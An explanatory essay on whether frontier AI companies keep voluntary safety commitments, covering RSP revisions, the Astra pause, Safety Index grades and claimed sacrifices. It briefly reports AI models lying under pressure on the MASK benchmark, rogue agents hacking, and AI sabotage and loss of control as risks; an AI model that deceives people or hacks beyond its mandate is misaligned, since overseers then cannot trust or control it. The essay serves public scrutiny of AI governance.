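Anthropic's explanations changed. A spokesperson first said that the bill represented proposals the company had been advocating since June and called them "sensible policies". Anthony Cimino, who runs its federal lobbying, then said that congressional offices had wanted to see those proposals as a bill. He said the draft left out some things Anthropic would like, partly because the ideas about pacing were so new. The company said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

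In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that a draft shows what a company is asking for and that lawmakers will start bargaining from there, even though everyone knows it isn't the company's ideal law.

On December 7 Amodei said he had not read the text and his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He also acknowledged mistakes. His account may well be true, since the head of a large company can't read everything. If so, the draft would be weak evidence of Amodei's own motives but stronger evidence of the company's, because the people who speak to Congress for Anthropic thought it would want these terms.

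The draft doesn't prove bad faith. Anthropic may have judged that Congress would pass nothing stronger, and a modest law can do more good than a stricter bill that fails. But Anthropic could have supported the existing FRONTIER Act, and a company seeking the strongest possible law would have had little reason to propose a higher bar for blocking its own models. The rewritten draft should be more informative than the apologies, particularly if Anthropic lowers that bar as well as reducing the bill's effect on state laws.

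## Have AI companies kept their safety promises?

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to probe their own models for dangerous behavior (red-teaming) and to protect their models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The commitments carried no penalties, and nobody was assigned to check whether companies kept them.

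Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. A company earned a point for each "yes" supported by its public documents up to the end of 2024. One of the four questions drawn from the commitment to research risks to society was whether the company empowers its trust and safety team. Only Google and Inflection earned that point, which required naming the team and showing that it had adequate resources or the authority to act. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

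The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. Companies did much better on some commitments than on others.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can and can't do | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
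| Red-team models | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

The 92% figure is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models got those points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%. The paper's summary gives 17% for protecting model weights, apparently because it counts Palantir as 0%, while the detailed results count it as 100%.

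Companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Early joiners also did better in the utilities' Climate Challenge. But the White House commitments suited the leading labs best, and some later signers hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that guards its weights well but keeps the details secret gets a zero, and secrecy about security can be sensible. A company can also earn points for what it would have done anyway. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which helps them advertise the models. Wang and colleagues had no scores from before the pledge and none for companies that hadn't signed, so they couldn't tell whether signing changed anyone's behavior. They also ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis to treat companies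 equally, so a journalist's evidence that a company had broken its word could not lower its score.

### The Seoul commitments and the AI Safety Index

Companies promised more at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris the following February and to define what level of risk would be intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Only 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. xAI had a draft ready in time and planned to revise it within three months, but took six. Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu) still had no framework in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

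The institute's AI Safety Index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as governance and risk assessment. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected company documents, news reports and survey answers up to June 3. Five companies answered the survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

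| Company | White House score, end of 2024 | Index score, July 2026 (4.3 is an A+) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | 83% | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (all of Google) | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 67% | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | Did not sign | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | 0.47 | F |
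| Mistral | Did not sign | 0.33 | F |

The Index grades a company's practices, not whether it keeps its promises. DeepSeek and Mistral both got an F for their missing frameworks, but only Mistral had promised to publish one. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful and often can't tell poor transparency from poor safety.

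The institute also isn't neutral, since it campaigns for restrictions on AI. One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence that the institute itself organized in 2025. One of the seven experts founded the campaign group Encode, and OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, an Encode employee. A company with a poor grade could reasonably object to both the indicator and the choice of expert. The findings about broken or weakened promises are easier to defend, because anyone can compare the published texts.

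### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, which aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date". In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and that the team never got close to 20%.

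OpenAI's promise of 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 should have become easier to keep as the company acquired more chips. But OpenAI never explained how it would spread that computing power over the four years, which left it some room to argue about whether it was keeping the promise. In August 2024 Altman said that the company was still committed to at least 20%, but for safety efforts "across the entire company". That wording let OpenAI count work such as filtering ChatGPT's answers, and outsiders couldn't check the total.

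If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI broke its promise to the team. Its leaders may have meant it in 2023 and changed their minds when product teams wanted the same chips. But such conflicts test sincerity, so the refusals are good evidence of OpenAI's priorities by early 2024. The refusals did not affect its score from Wang and colleagues, who gave OpenAI the point for advancing safety research.

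### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI's finished framework, published on August 20, 2025, included a numerical limit. The company would deploy a system only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. This was a generous limit, since xAI's leading model, Grok 4, already had a rate of about 43%. About a week later xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, and reported that its rate was about 72%.

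xAI's breach came only a week after its framework, so circumstances had little time to change. That makes it harder to excuse than a breach that follows years of growing competition. Honesty under pressure may matter less in a coding tool than in a chatbot, but if xAI thought so, it could have said so in the framework.

Still, xAI published the embarrassing number itself, which a company carefully faking its commitment would have avoided. More likely, nobody there treated the limit as a condition for releasing a model. The Future of Life Institute similarly found in 2026 that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision.

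### Google's late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and offered it free to the public within days. About three weeks later, it published a model card, a short document describing a model's abilities and safety tests. Google had promised the White House to publish a report on every significant new model, but said this release was "experimental". That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments, according to Time. Google replied that it was honoring them.

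Google probably didn't technically break either promise, because neither set a deadline for reports or specified how to treat experimental releases. But a safety report is less useful once people have been using the model for three weeks.

A promise this vague reveals little about the company that made it, since sincere and insincere companies can both claim to have kept it. How a company uses the vagueness is slightly more informative. If Google had finished its safety tests before the release, it would have lost little by publishing the results at the same time. If it hadn't, releasing before the tests were finished was a more serious problem than the missing report.

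### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, committing to pause training or delay releases whenever its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. On February 24, 2026, it replaced the policy with a third version that contains no such general promise.

The old promise always had an exception. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic do so if a competitor was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that this made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

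But the third version was a real change. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if competitors were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and will adopt stricter ones only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if the company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

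Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high. The US government had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Finally, a single company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards, since the research organization RAND considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

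Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, gave a more revealing account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down nearly as much. He didn't think either was a good idea, and he believed the old rules were distorting how Anthropic assessed risk. Staff have a strong reason to conclude that a model isn't dangerous if finding otherwise would stop the company.

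Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added some new promises. It said it would publish a risk report every three to six months, covering some internal models as well as public ones, and a list of safety goals that it described as nonbinding. It also promised to delay development if it had a clear lead, or if all its close competitors had strong safety measures and Anthropic didn't. Karnofsky expects the promises to delay to have little effect, because Anthropic can rarely be sure what its competitors are doing.

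Many of the critics don't think Anthropic should have kept the old policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks the policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should answer for having made the promise. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. When someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear". Hubinger now says he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move.

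Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and benefited from the impression that the policy was binding. A commenter on Karnofsky's post adds that some people made career decisions because of the promise to pause. Karnofsky replies that he always expected the policy to change a lot and that a voluntary pause was never one of its core goals. He says he has seen few specific examples of people who relied on it, but he wishes the original policy hadn't given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

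Anthropic had always said that it could revise the policy, and it did so before any model had clearly required a pause, so it didn't break its promise in the way xAI did. But the promise mattered only when keeping it would be expensive. If a company can withdraw a promise as that point approaches, the promise gives outsiders very little protection.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place. One of the Index's reviewers blamed Anthropic for having "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but OpenAI had added its own exception for competitors' behavior in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's revision.

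All four companies had agreed at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. That promise is hard to reconcile with a right to go ahead because a competitor has done so, although each company could choose its own thresholds under the Seoul text.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI seems to have kept a similar promise on August 7, 2026, when it delayed a model called Astra because of its hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

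OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) confirms that the company also paused some training. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold while it tried smaller ones. OpenAI said it did this because of a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

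OpenAI did not say that the framework had required it to pause. The April 2025 version required it to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI let some work on Astra continue under its strictest safeguards and kept a significant number of other tasks paused. Whether this satisfied the rule depends on whether Astra had reached the Critical level and whether the new safeguards were adequate, and OpenAI judged both itself. Its actions were largely consistent with keeping its promise, but outsiders can't confirm that it did everything it had promised.

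OpenAI reported that the pause caused expensive delays to its research, and its new monitoring system used about a fifth as much computing power as the AI activity it watched. OpenAI also interrupted training, which outsiders can't see. A company interested only in appearances might have delayed the release but kept training in secret.

But OpenAI also had selfish reasons to be careful. Another security incident could have damaged its reputation and business. In June the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend a new model days after its release, so OpenAI had reason to fear the same if it hurried. OpenAI may also have lost less ground to competitors than it seemed, since Anthropic had temporarily paused some of its own training (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The delay was also fairly short, since OpenAI had released Astra by November.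 The pause is therefore moderate evidence of sincerity, and stronger evidence that a safety framework can still affect what a lab does.

### Telling honest revision from retreat

A company that cares about safety should sometimes change its promises. It may learn that a test doesn't work, or that a safeguard takes up effort that would do more good elsewhere. A company backing out of an expensive promise will give the same reasons, so outsiders need other evidence to tell the two apart.

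It helps to ask whether the company learned anything new. Anthropic couldn't easily have known in 2023 how ambiguous its biology tests would be. But its argument about competitors was not new. When METR introduced the idea of such policies that year, it discussed the danger that careful companies would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, and suggested including an exception. Karnofsky also says the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. Anthropic could have started with a broader exception, though that would probably have won it less trust.

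The timing of Anthropic's revision is harder to interpret. Anthropic admitted that it might not pause and accepted the criticism, which counts in its favor because it could have kept its promise on paper and found, each time, that its newest model was just below the threshold. Williams and Freund were also worried at first, but decided that honesty about the company's limits was better than a promise it wouldn't keep. But a company that expects to reach a threshold within two years also has a selfish reason to change the rule before critics can point to a particular dangerous model.

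California's Senate Bill 53 may have added another reason by making it risky for a company to leave a promise in its framework that it doesn't intend to honor. Anthropic says it meets its legal duties through a separate document, so the law may not have influenced its decision.

A single revision should therefore change our opinion of a company only modestly. Suppose we think a lab has a 50% chance of being sincere, and that 60% of sincere labs and 90% of insincere ones would have dropped such a promise in its position. Our estimate should then fall to 40%. Several revisions would be stronger evidence, especially if they all made it easier to release a model. Anthropic, whose policy had reached version 3.4 by July 8, 2026, has a mixed record by this standard. The third version removed the promise to pause and weakened future security commitments, but it also added sabotage by AI systems to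 the risks the policy covers.

Anthropic's actions when safety becomes expensive will be better evidence of its commitment than the wording of its next safety policy. Mowshowitz expects the company to find a reason to go ahead in nearly every case. He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever pauses for a long time at significant cost to itself.

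## What do the sacrifices AI companies point to show?

An AI company accused of dropping its promises once they become expensive can reply that it has already given up a lot for safety. The most detailed argument of this kind took place in October 2026, after Politico published Anthropic's draft bill. Nathan Calvin of Encode listed nine things Anthropic had done over the past year that, as Mowshowitz put it, raised the question of what Anthropic even is. Dario Amodei replied with nine choices from the same period that he said had been "very costly to us commercially".

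### The two lists

Amodei answered Calvin's items in groups.

| What Calvin listed | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team designing Anthropic's own chips; deals for $500 billion of computing power; Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks; heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research | Ordinary business that began before his September call to slow down |
| The revised scaling policy; a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally | Anthropic needed the flexibility |
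| A letter telling Congress that hacking by Claude was due to a misconfiguration and not to misaligned goals; a comment that "you can't do safety from second place"; the leaked bill | Anthropic should have handled these better |

Calvin conceded that Anthropic had walked back the letter and that the bill contained good provisions. Amodei called Calvin's criticism constructive and honest, and took responsibility for the last three items. But Mowshowitz thinks Amodei doesn't regard that number of errors as clearly too high, since a company that never made a mistake would probably be too cautious.

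Calling the first four items ordinary business partly supports Calvin, because it means Anthropic buys chips and speeds up its research much as any frontier lab would. Amodei defends this by saying that his strategy requires Anthropic to stay at the frontier.

These are the nine choices that Amodei listed:

- supporting SB 53 and other state laws
- strict safeguards against biological misuse
- delaying the release of its Mythos model
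- publishing Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, about how slowly politics responds to AI
- refusing the Pentagon's terms for using Claude
- supporting limits on exports of advanced chips
- refusing to sell to companies based in China
- publishing long reports on its models and their risks
- giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up something substantial by making these choices, and he doesn't think any of them was a scheme. In several cases, though, he thinks other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to choose as it did, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see.

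The nine choices involve very different amounts of sacrifice. Publishing an essay requires almost none, although it may annoy politicians. Export limits hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Turning away Chinese-owned customers cost Anthropic revenue (several hundred million dollars, Amodei said in February 2026), but it may also have made Claude harder for competitors to copy.

Each man also picked his own examples. To know how often Anthropic chooses safety over revenue, we would need a list of every decision in which the two conflicted, including those that neither Calvin nor the public heard about. Without that list, it makes more sense to examine the strongest cases one at a time. For each, we can ask what was given up, who bore the loss, whether the company could reverse the decision, and, most importantly, whether a company that cared only about money would have done the same.

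### The dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It later asked Anthropic to allow any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk if it didn't give in by February 27, 2026. That label is meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit.

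Anthropic refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon applied the label. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same night.

The contract was a small loss. Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $14 billion a year, so even the full $200 million would have been about 1.4% of that. The label was far more dangerous because military contractors might have had to drop Claude too. Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the label could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026. A federal judge blocked it with an injunction in March, but Anthropic couldn't have counted on that when it refused.

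Anthropic's shareholders bore most of the risk, though agencies that relied on Claude also had to replace it. Anthropic could have accepted the Pentagon's terms at any time, but it could not remove the label or repair its relations with the government on its own.

A purely commercial company would probably have found a way to sign. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's standard. OpenAI said its agreement protected much the same limits, and it revised the wording after critics called it too weak. Anthropic could have looked for similar wording and claimed that its limits were protected. Its refusal is the best evidence on Amodei's list because it knew about the threat in advance.

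The refusal was also good publicity. Claude reached the top of Apple's US app chart within about a day, and by April Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year. Most of that revenue comes from businesses, which had other reasons to buy Claude, so the dispute probably explains little of the growth. The refusal was still a risk, even though it turned out well. But if another lab refuses similar terms in a few years, its leaders will know that customers may reward them, so their refusal will be weaker evidence of sincere commitment to safety.

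Anthropic's leaders may also have expected staff to resign if they gave in. Even if they acted purely on principle, their refusal doesn't show that they would delay building the next model, because the dispute was about how a customer could use a finished one.

### Withholding Mythos

By late February 2026, Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, it gave access only to selected organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic did not make a model of this class generally available until June.

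It gave up several months of sales of its best model and offered the selected organizations up to $100 million of free use. Other people also bore some of the burden. A hospital outside the group could not use Mythos to find flaws in its own systems, although it benefited when Microsoft fixed Windows.

How much revenue Anthropic gave up depends on how much it could have sold. If it had enough computers to serve only a tenth of the customers who wanted Mythos, it lost only a tenth of the sales outsiders might imagine. Such a shortage would also have been a commercial reason to wait, as skeptics suspected at the time. Restricting access made it harder for competitors to train their own models on Mythos's answers, and the news that the model was too dangerous to sell was good advertising.

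If Anthropic restricted the model because it lacked computing capacity, the release should have followed the arrival of new computers, or better safeguards if the reason was safety. Anthropic was working on both that spring, so the June date doesn't show which reason was behind the restriction. Anthropic could also end the restriction whenever it liked.

The delay is moderate evidence of sincerity. A purely commercial company might well have restricted Mythos for a few weeks to avoid blame for a wave of hacking, but it would have had less reason to wait for months unless it was short of computing power.

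### Safeguards against biological weapons

Anthropic runs filters called classifiers that check conversations for signs that someone is trying to make a biological weapon. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. They also block some harmless questions from biologists, who may then buy a competitor's model. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei said that Anthropic had seen worrying results in tests of how much its models help people with dangerous biology, and had blocked possible attempts at misuse.

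Anthropic could loosen the filters at any time, but as long as it keeps them, they add to the cost of every answer. A company that only wanted praise for announcing the filters would be tempted to weaken them quietly later.

A purely commercial company would have some filters too. OpenAI introduced similar safeguards in 2025, and a lab whose model helped to start an epidemic might not survive the lawsuits. Anthropic's filters are therefore evidence of commitment only to the extent that they are stricter than its own interests require. Mowshowitz calls them "crazy aggressive", which suggests the gap is large. Outsiders could measure it by asking every company's models the same harmless biology questions and counting refusals, though a high count might also mean that the filters were imprecise.

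### The public benefit fund

Anthropic's shareholders paid for the gift of 5% of its stock. If the company created new shares for the fund, a 1% stake in Anthropic would shrink to about 0.95%. The gift is harder to reverse than a delayed release or a filter, because Anthropic can't easily take back shares it has handed over.

Purely commercial companies make such gifts too, but usually smaller ones. Before Google sold shares to the public in 2004, its founders said they would give about 1% of its stock and profits to charity. Anthropic's gift also came shortly before a share sale, when it had a particular reason to look generous.

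Like the founders' pledges, the gift is better evidence of generosity than of commitment to safety, because Anthropic did not have to hold back a model or turn away a customer to make it.

### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI can also point to the 2026 share sale that Altman called off on safety grounds. The delay may have been expensive, since OpenAI needs a great deal of money for data centers. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's listing on November 19 raised a record $81 billion. But OpenAI can still raise money privately, so it lost the difference between what the share sale would have raised and what it can raise privately. Employees and early investors who had hoped to sell their shares will also have to wait.

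OpenAI can reverse the decision by listing in 2027. It also isn't obvious how postponing a share sale makes a model safer, though it might spare executives some pressure from new shareholders during a dangerous period, and it leaves them more time for safety.

Altman's explanation could also mean that news of rogue agents would have frightened investors and lowered the price. In that case, OpenAI was waiting for a better market, as any company would. Postponing also let it avoid publishing detailed accounts of its finances and risks. The postponement is therefore weak evidence of sincerity. OpenAI's training pause in August is better evidence because it dealt directly with a danger.

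### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large American labs have fewer sacrifices to point to, and the clearest ones are older or smaller.

In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage. It also promised not to build AI for weapons. The contract was small, though Google had hoped much larger ones would follow. A company worried about losing engineers might have done the same for commercial reasons. Google dropped the promise in 2025.

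Google also kept its LaMDA chatbot from the general public before ChatGPT came out. Executives gave staff a commercial reason, that mistakes would hurt Google's reputation more than a startup's. The company released a chatbot within four months of ChatGPT's launch.

Meta announced a speech generator called Voicebox in 2023 but withheld it because people might misuse it. Meta deserves some credit, but Voicebox was a research project that earned nothing, and Meta's main business did not depend on it.

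xAI restricted Grok's ability to undress people in photographs in January 2026, by which time several governments were investigating the company and two had blocked Grok. A company with no interest in safety would have done the same under that much pressure.

These companies may have made other sacrifices that outsiders never heard about. Anthropic advertises its sacrifices more than they do, partly because a reputation for safety is worth more to a company that uses it to attract employees and customers.

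### The measures of November 30, 2026

On November 30, Amodei published a second essay on slowing down, with a list of things Anthropic was already doing. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarizes them and notes that Amodei described them as experiments, not permanent commitments:

- It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.
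- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- It moved dozens of technical staff from work on capabilities to safety and security, and was moving over 100 more, including some of its most senior capability researchers.
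- It tightened its own security, fixing more than 18,000 flaws.

Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would halve its lead.

But Anthropic could still use the chips for other work during the pause. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. A commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would now spend the time on the later stages of their training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic could answer the question by publishing its training schedule from before the decision, or by letting its embedded evaluators confirm that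 schedule.

The release pause could cost more than the other measures, because customers pay only for models they can use. Eadicicco (2026) reported it as the main news in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The cost depends on how long the filters take to improve. Once the 14 days are over, Anthropic can keep using its best model for its own work during the pause.

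Moving the researchers to safety work got less attention but may be the hardest measure to reverse. Anthropic can end a waiting period with an email, but someone who has led a safety project for six months may not want to go back, and the company loses whatever she would have contributed to the next model.

A purely commercial company would have done some of this. Better security protects Anthropic's most valuable asset, and a better-behaved model is easier to sell. OpenAI had also slowed down that autumn, so Anthropic risked less by waiting. A promise to hold back its best model from research, even briefly, is harder to explain commercially.

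### Why did Anthropic's shares rise?

Anthropic's shares jumped when it delayed its next AI model, Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). They closed up 15.86% that day, while the Nasdaq rose 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). If investors had thought the delay would be expensive, the shares should have fallen.

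The shares had already risen by about 11% the previous Friday, before the essay came out, so the share price doesn't show that there was no sacrifice. *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking* (Tangermann, 2026) attributes much of the rise to rumors of a breakthrough in encryption, which Reuters partly confirmed the same day. Nobody can tell from the price how investors would have reacted to the essay alone. At most, it shows that they didn't expect losses large enough to outweigh the good news.

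Some investors may have welcomed the delay, since a company that can wait six weeks looks like it is ahead of its competitors. Anthropic had also completed its share sale 11 days earlier, so if the price had fallen, its employees and new shareholders would have lost money, but the company would still have had the $81 billion it raised.

### How much time the measures buy

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used a computer model to estimate how long the six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities. Their median estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) is only 2 to 3 days, though they suspect the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic did not stop its other research, so it can start the next model in January with better methods than it had in November.

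They expect more from the waiting period, but only if the company keeps it up the whole time AI is taking over AI research. The table gives their median estimates, which are very uncertain. The second row shows the longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require of every frontier company.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
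|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's promise covers only models that advance the frontier, and Anthropic decides which ones do. Its researchers can also use a new model for safety work from the first day. Because safety and capability research overlap so much, two honest managers could disagree about whether an experiment breaks the promise.

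Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, found the 14 days so inadequate that he was almost speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude will appear before humans lose control. Waiting 14 days for each would then delay that loss of control by 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but he now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a closer comparison.

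His figure is generous to Anthropic because it assumes no progress happens during the waits. Lifland and his colleagues expect a total delay of only a few weeks, but they measure the time until AI can do certain work, not the time until people lose control of AI, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

Häggström's best point is that Amodei knows a longer wait would be better. Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants the law to require. He is willing to wait longer only if competitors have to as well, the same condition the labs attach to a pause.

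The main reply is that a small step can test a method. Lifland wants a longer waiting period, but he thinks it is useful for Anthropic to practice waiting. Anthropic may learn two things that a regulator writing a 90-day rule would want to know: whether it can stop its own researchers from using a tool that would speed up their work, and where to draw the line between safety and capabilities.

For that to help anyone else, Anthropic would have to publish what happened, including any violations. The reply also has a weakness as evidence of sincerity, because a company that wanted to look careful while giving up little would offer a short experiment too. We would learn more if Anthropic extended the wait without being forced to, or kept waiting after a competitor overtook it.

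Häggström wants Anthropic to stop, whatever its competitors do. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it. Amodei replies in his essay that a pause is neither possible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely.

They disagree about the facts at least as much as about what they would sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives an example with made-up numbers. Suppose things have about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI first, but only 60% if a competitor does. If Anthropic alone stopped, a good outcome would become less likely, so even someone who would give up a fortune for safety should keep going. But the head of any frontier lab can make the same argument by assigning the 80% to their own company.

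## What can be learned from employees who leave, stay or speak out?

Employees see what a company's published policies leave out, such as which team gets the computers it asks for and who loses the argument before a release. Workers at the Texas City refinery described the danger before the explosion, while the injury statistics looked better than ever. A frontier lab's staff may likewise know whether the lab stays committed to safety when that conflicts with a launch date.

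But many employees who speak about their company own shares in it. Joshua Achiam testified for OpenAI in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against it. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that he acknowledged holding OpenAI equity worth more than $10 million. Critics have interests too. Ilya Sutskever, who testified about Sam Altman's dishonesty, put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). He also runs a competitor, Safe Superintelligence, so he had reasons both to protect OpenAI and to damage it.

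Employees' loyalties and grievances are harder to measure than their shares in the company. An employee may defend a lab because her friends work there, and someone who lost a power struggle may remember it as a dispute about safety. These people can still be right. We should give more weight to what they say against their own interests, and to anything that documents or other people can confirm.

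### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance and forecasting researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from ever criticizing the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned.

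Kokotajlo refused. His shares were worth about $1.7 million, roughly 85% of his family's wealth.

Vox reported on the agreements that May. Altman said he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to vested equity, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take the shares back. OpenAI released former employees from the agreements, and Kokotajlo kept his equity. His refusal is still strong evidence of his sincerity, because he had good reason to expect to lose the money.

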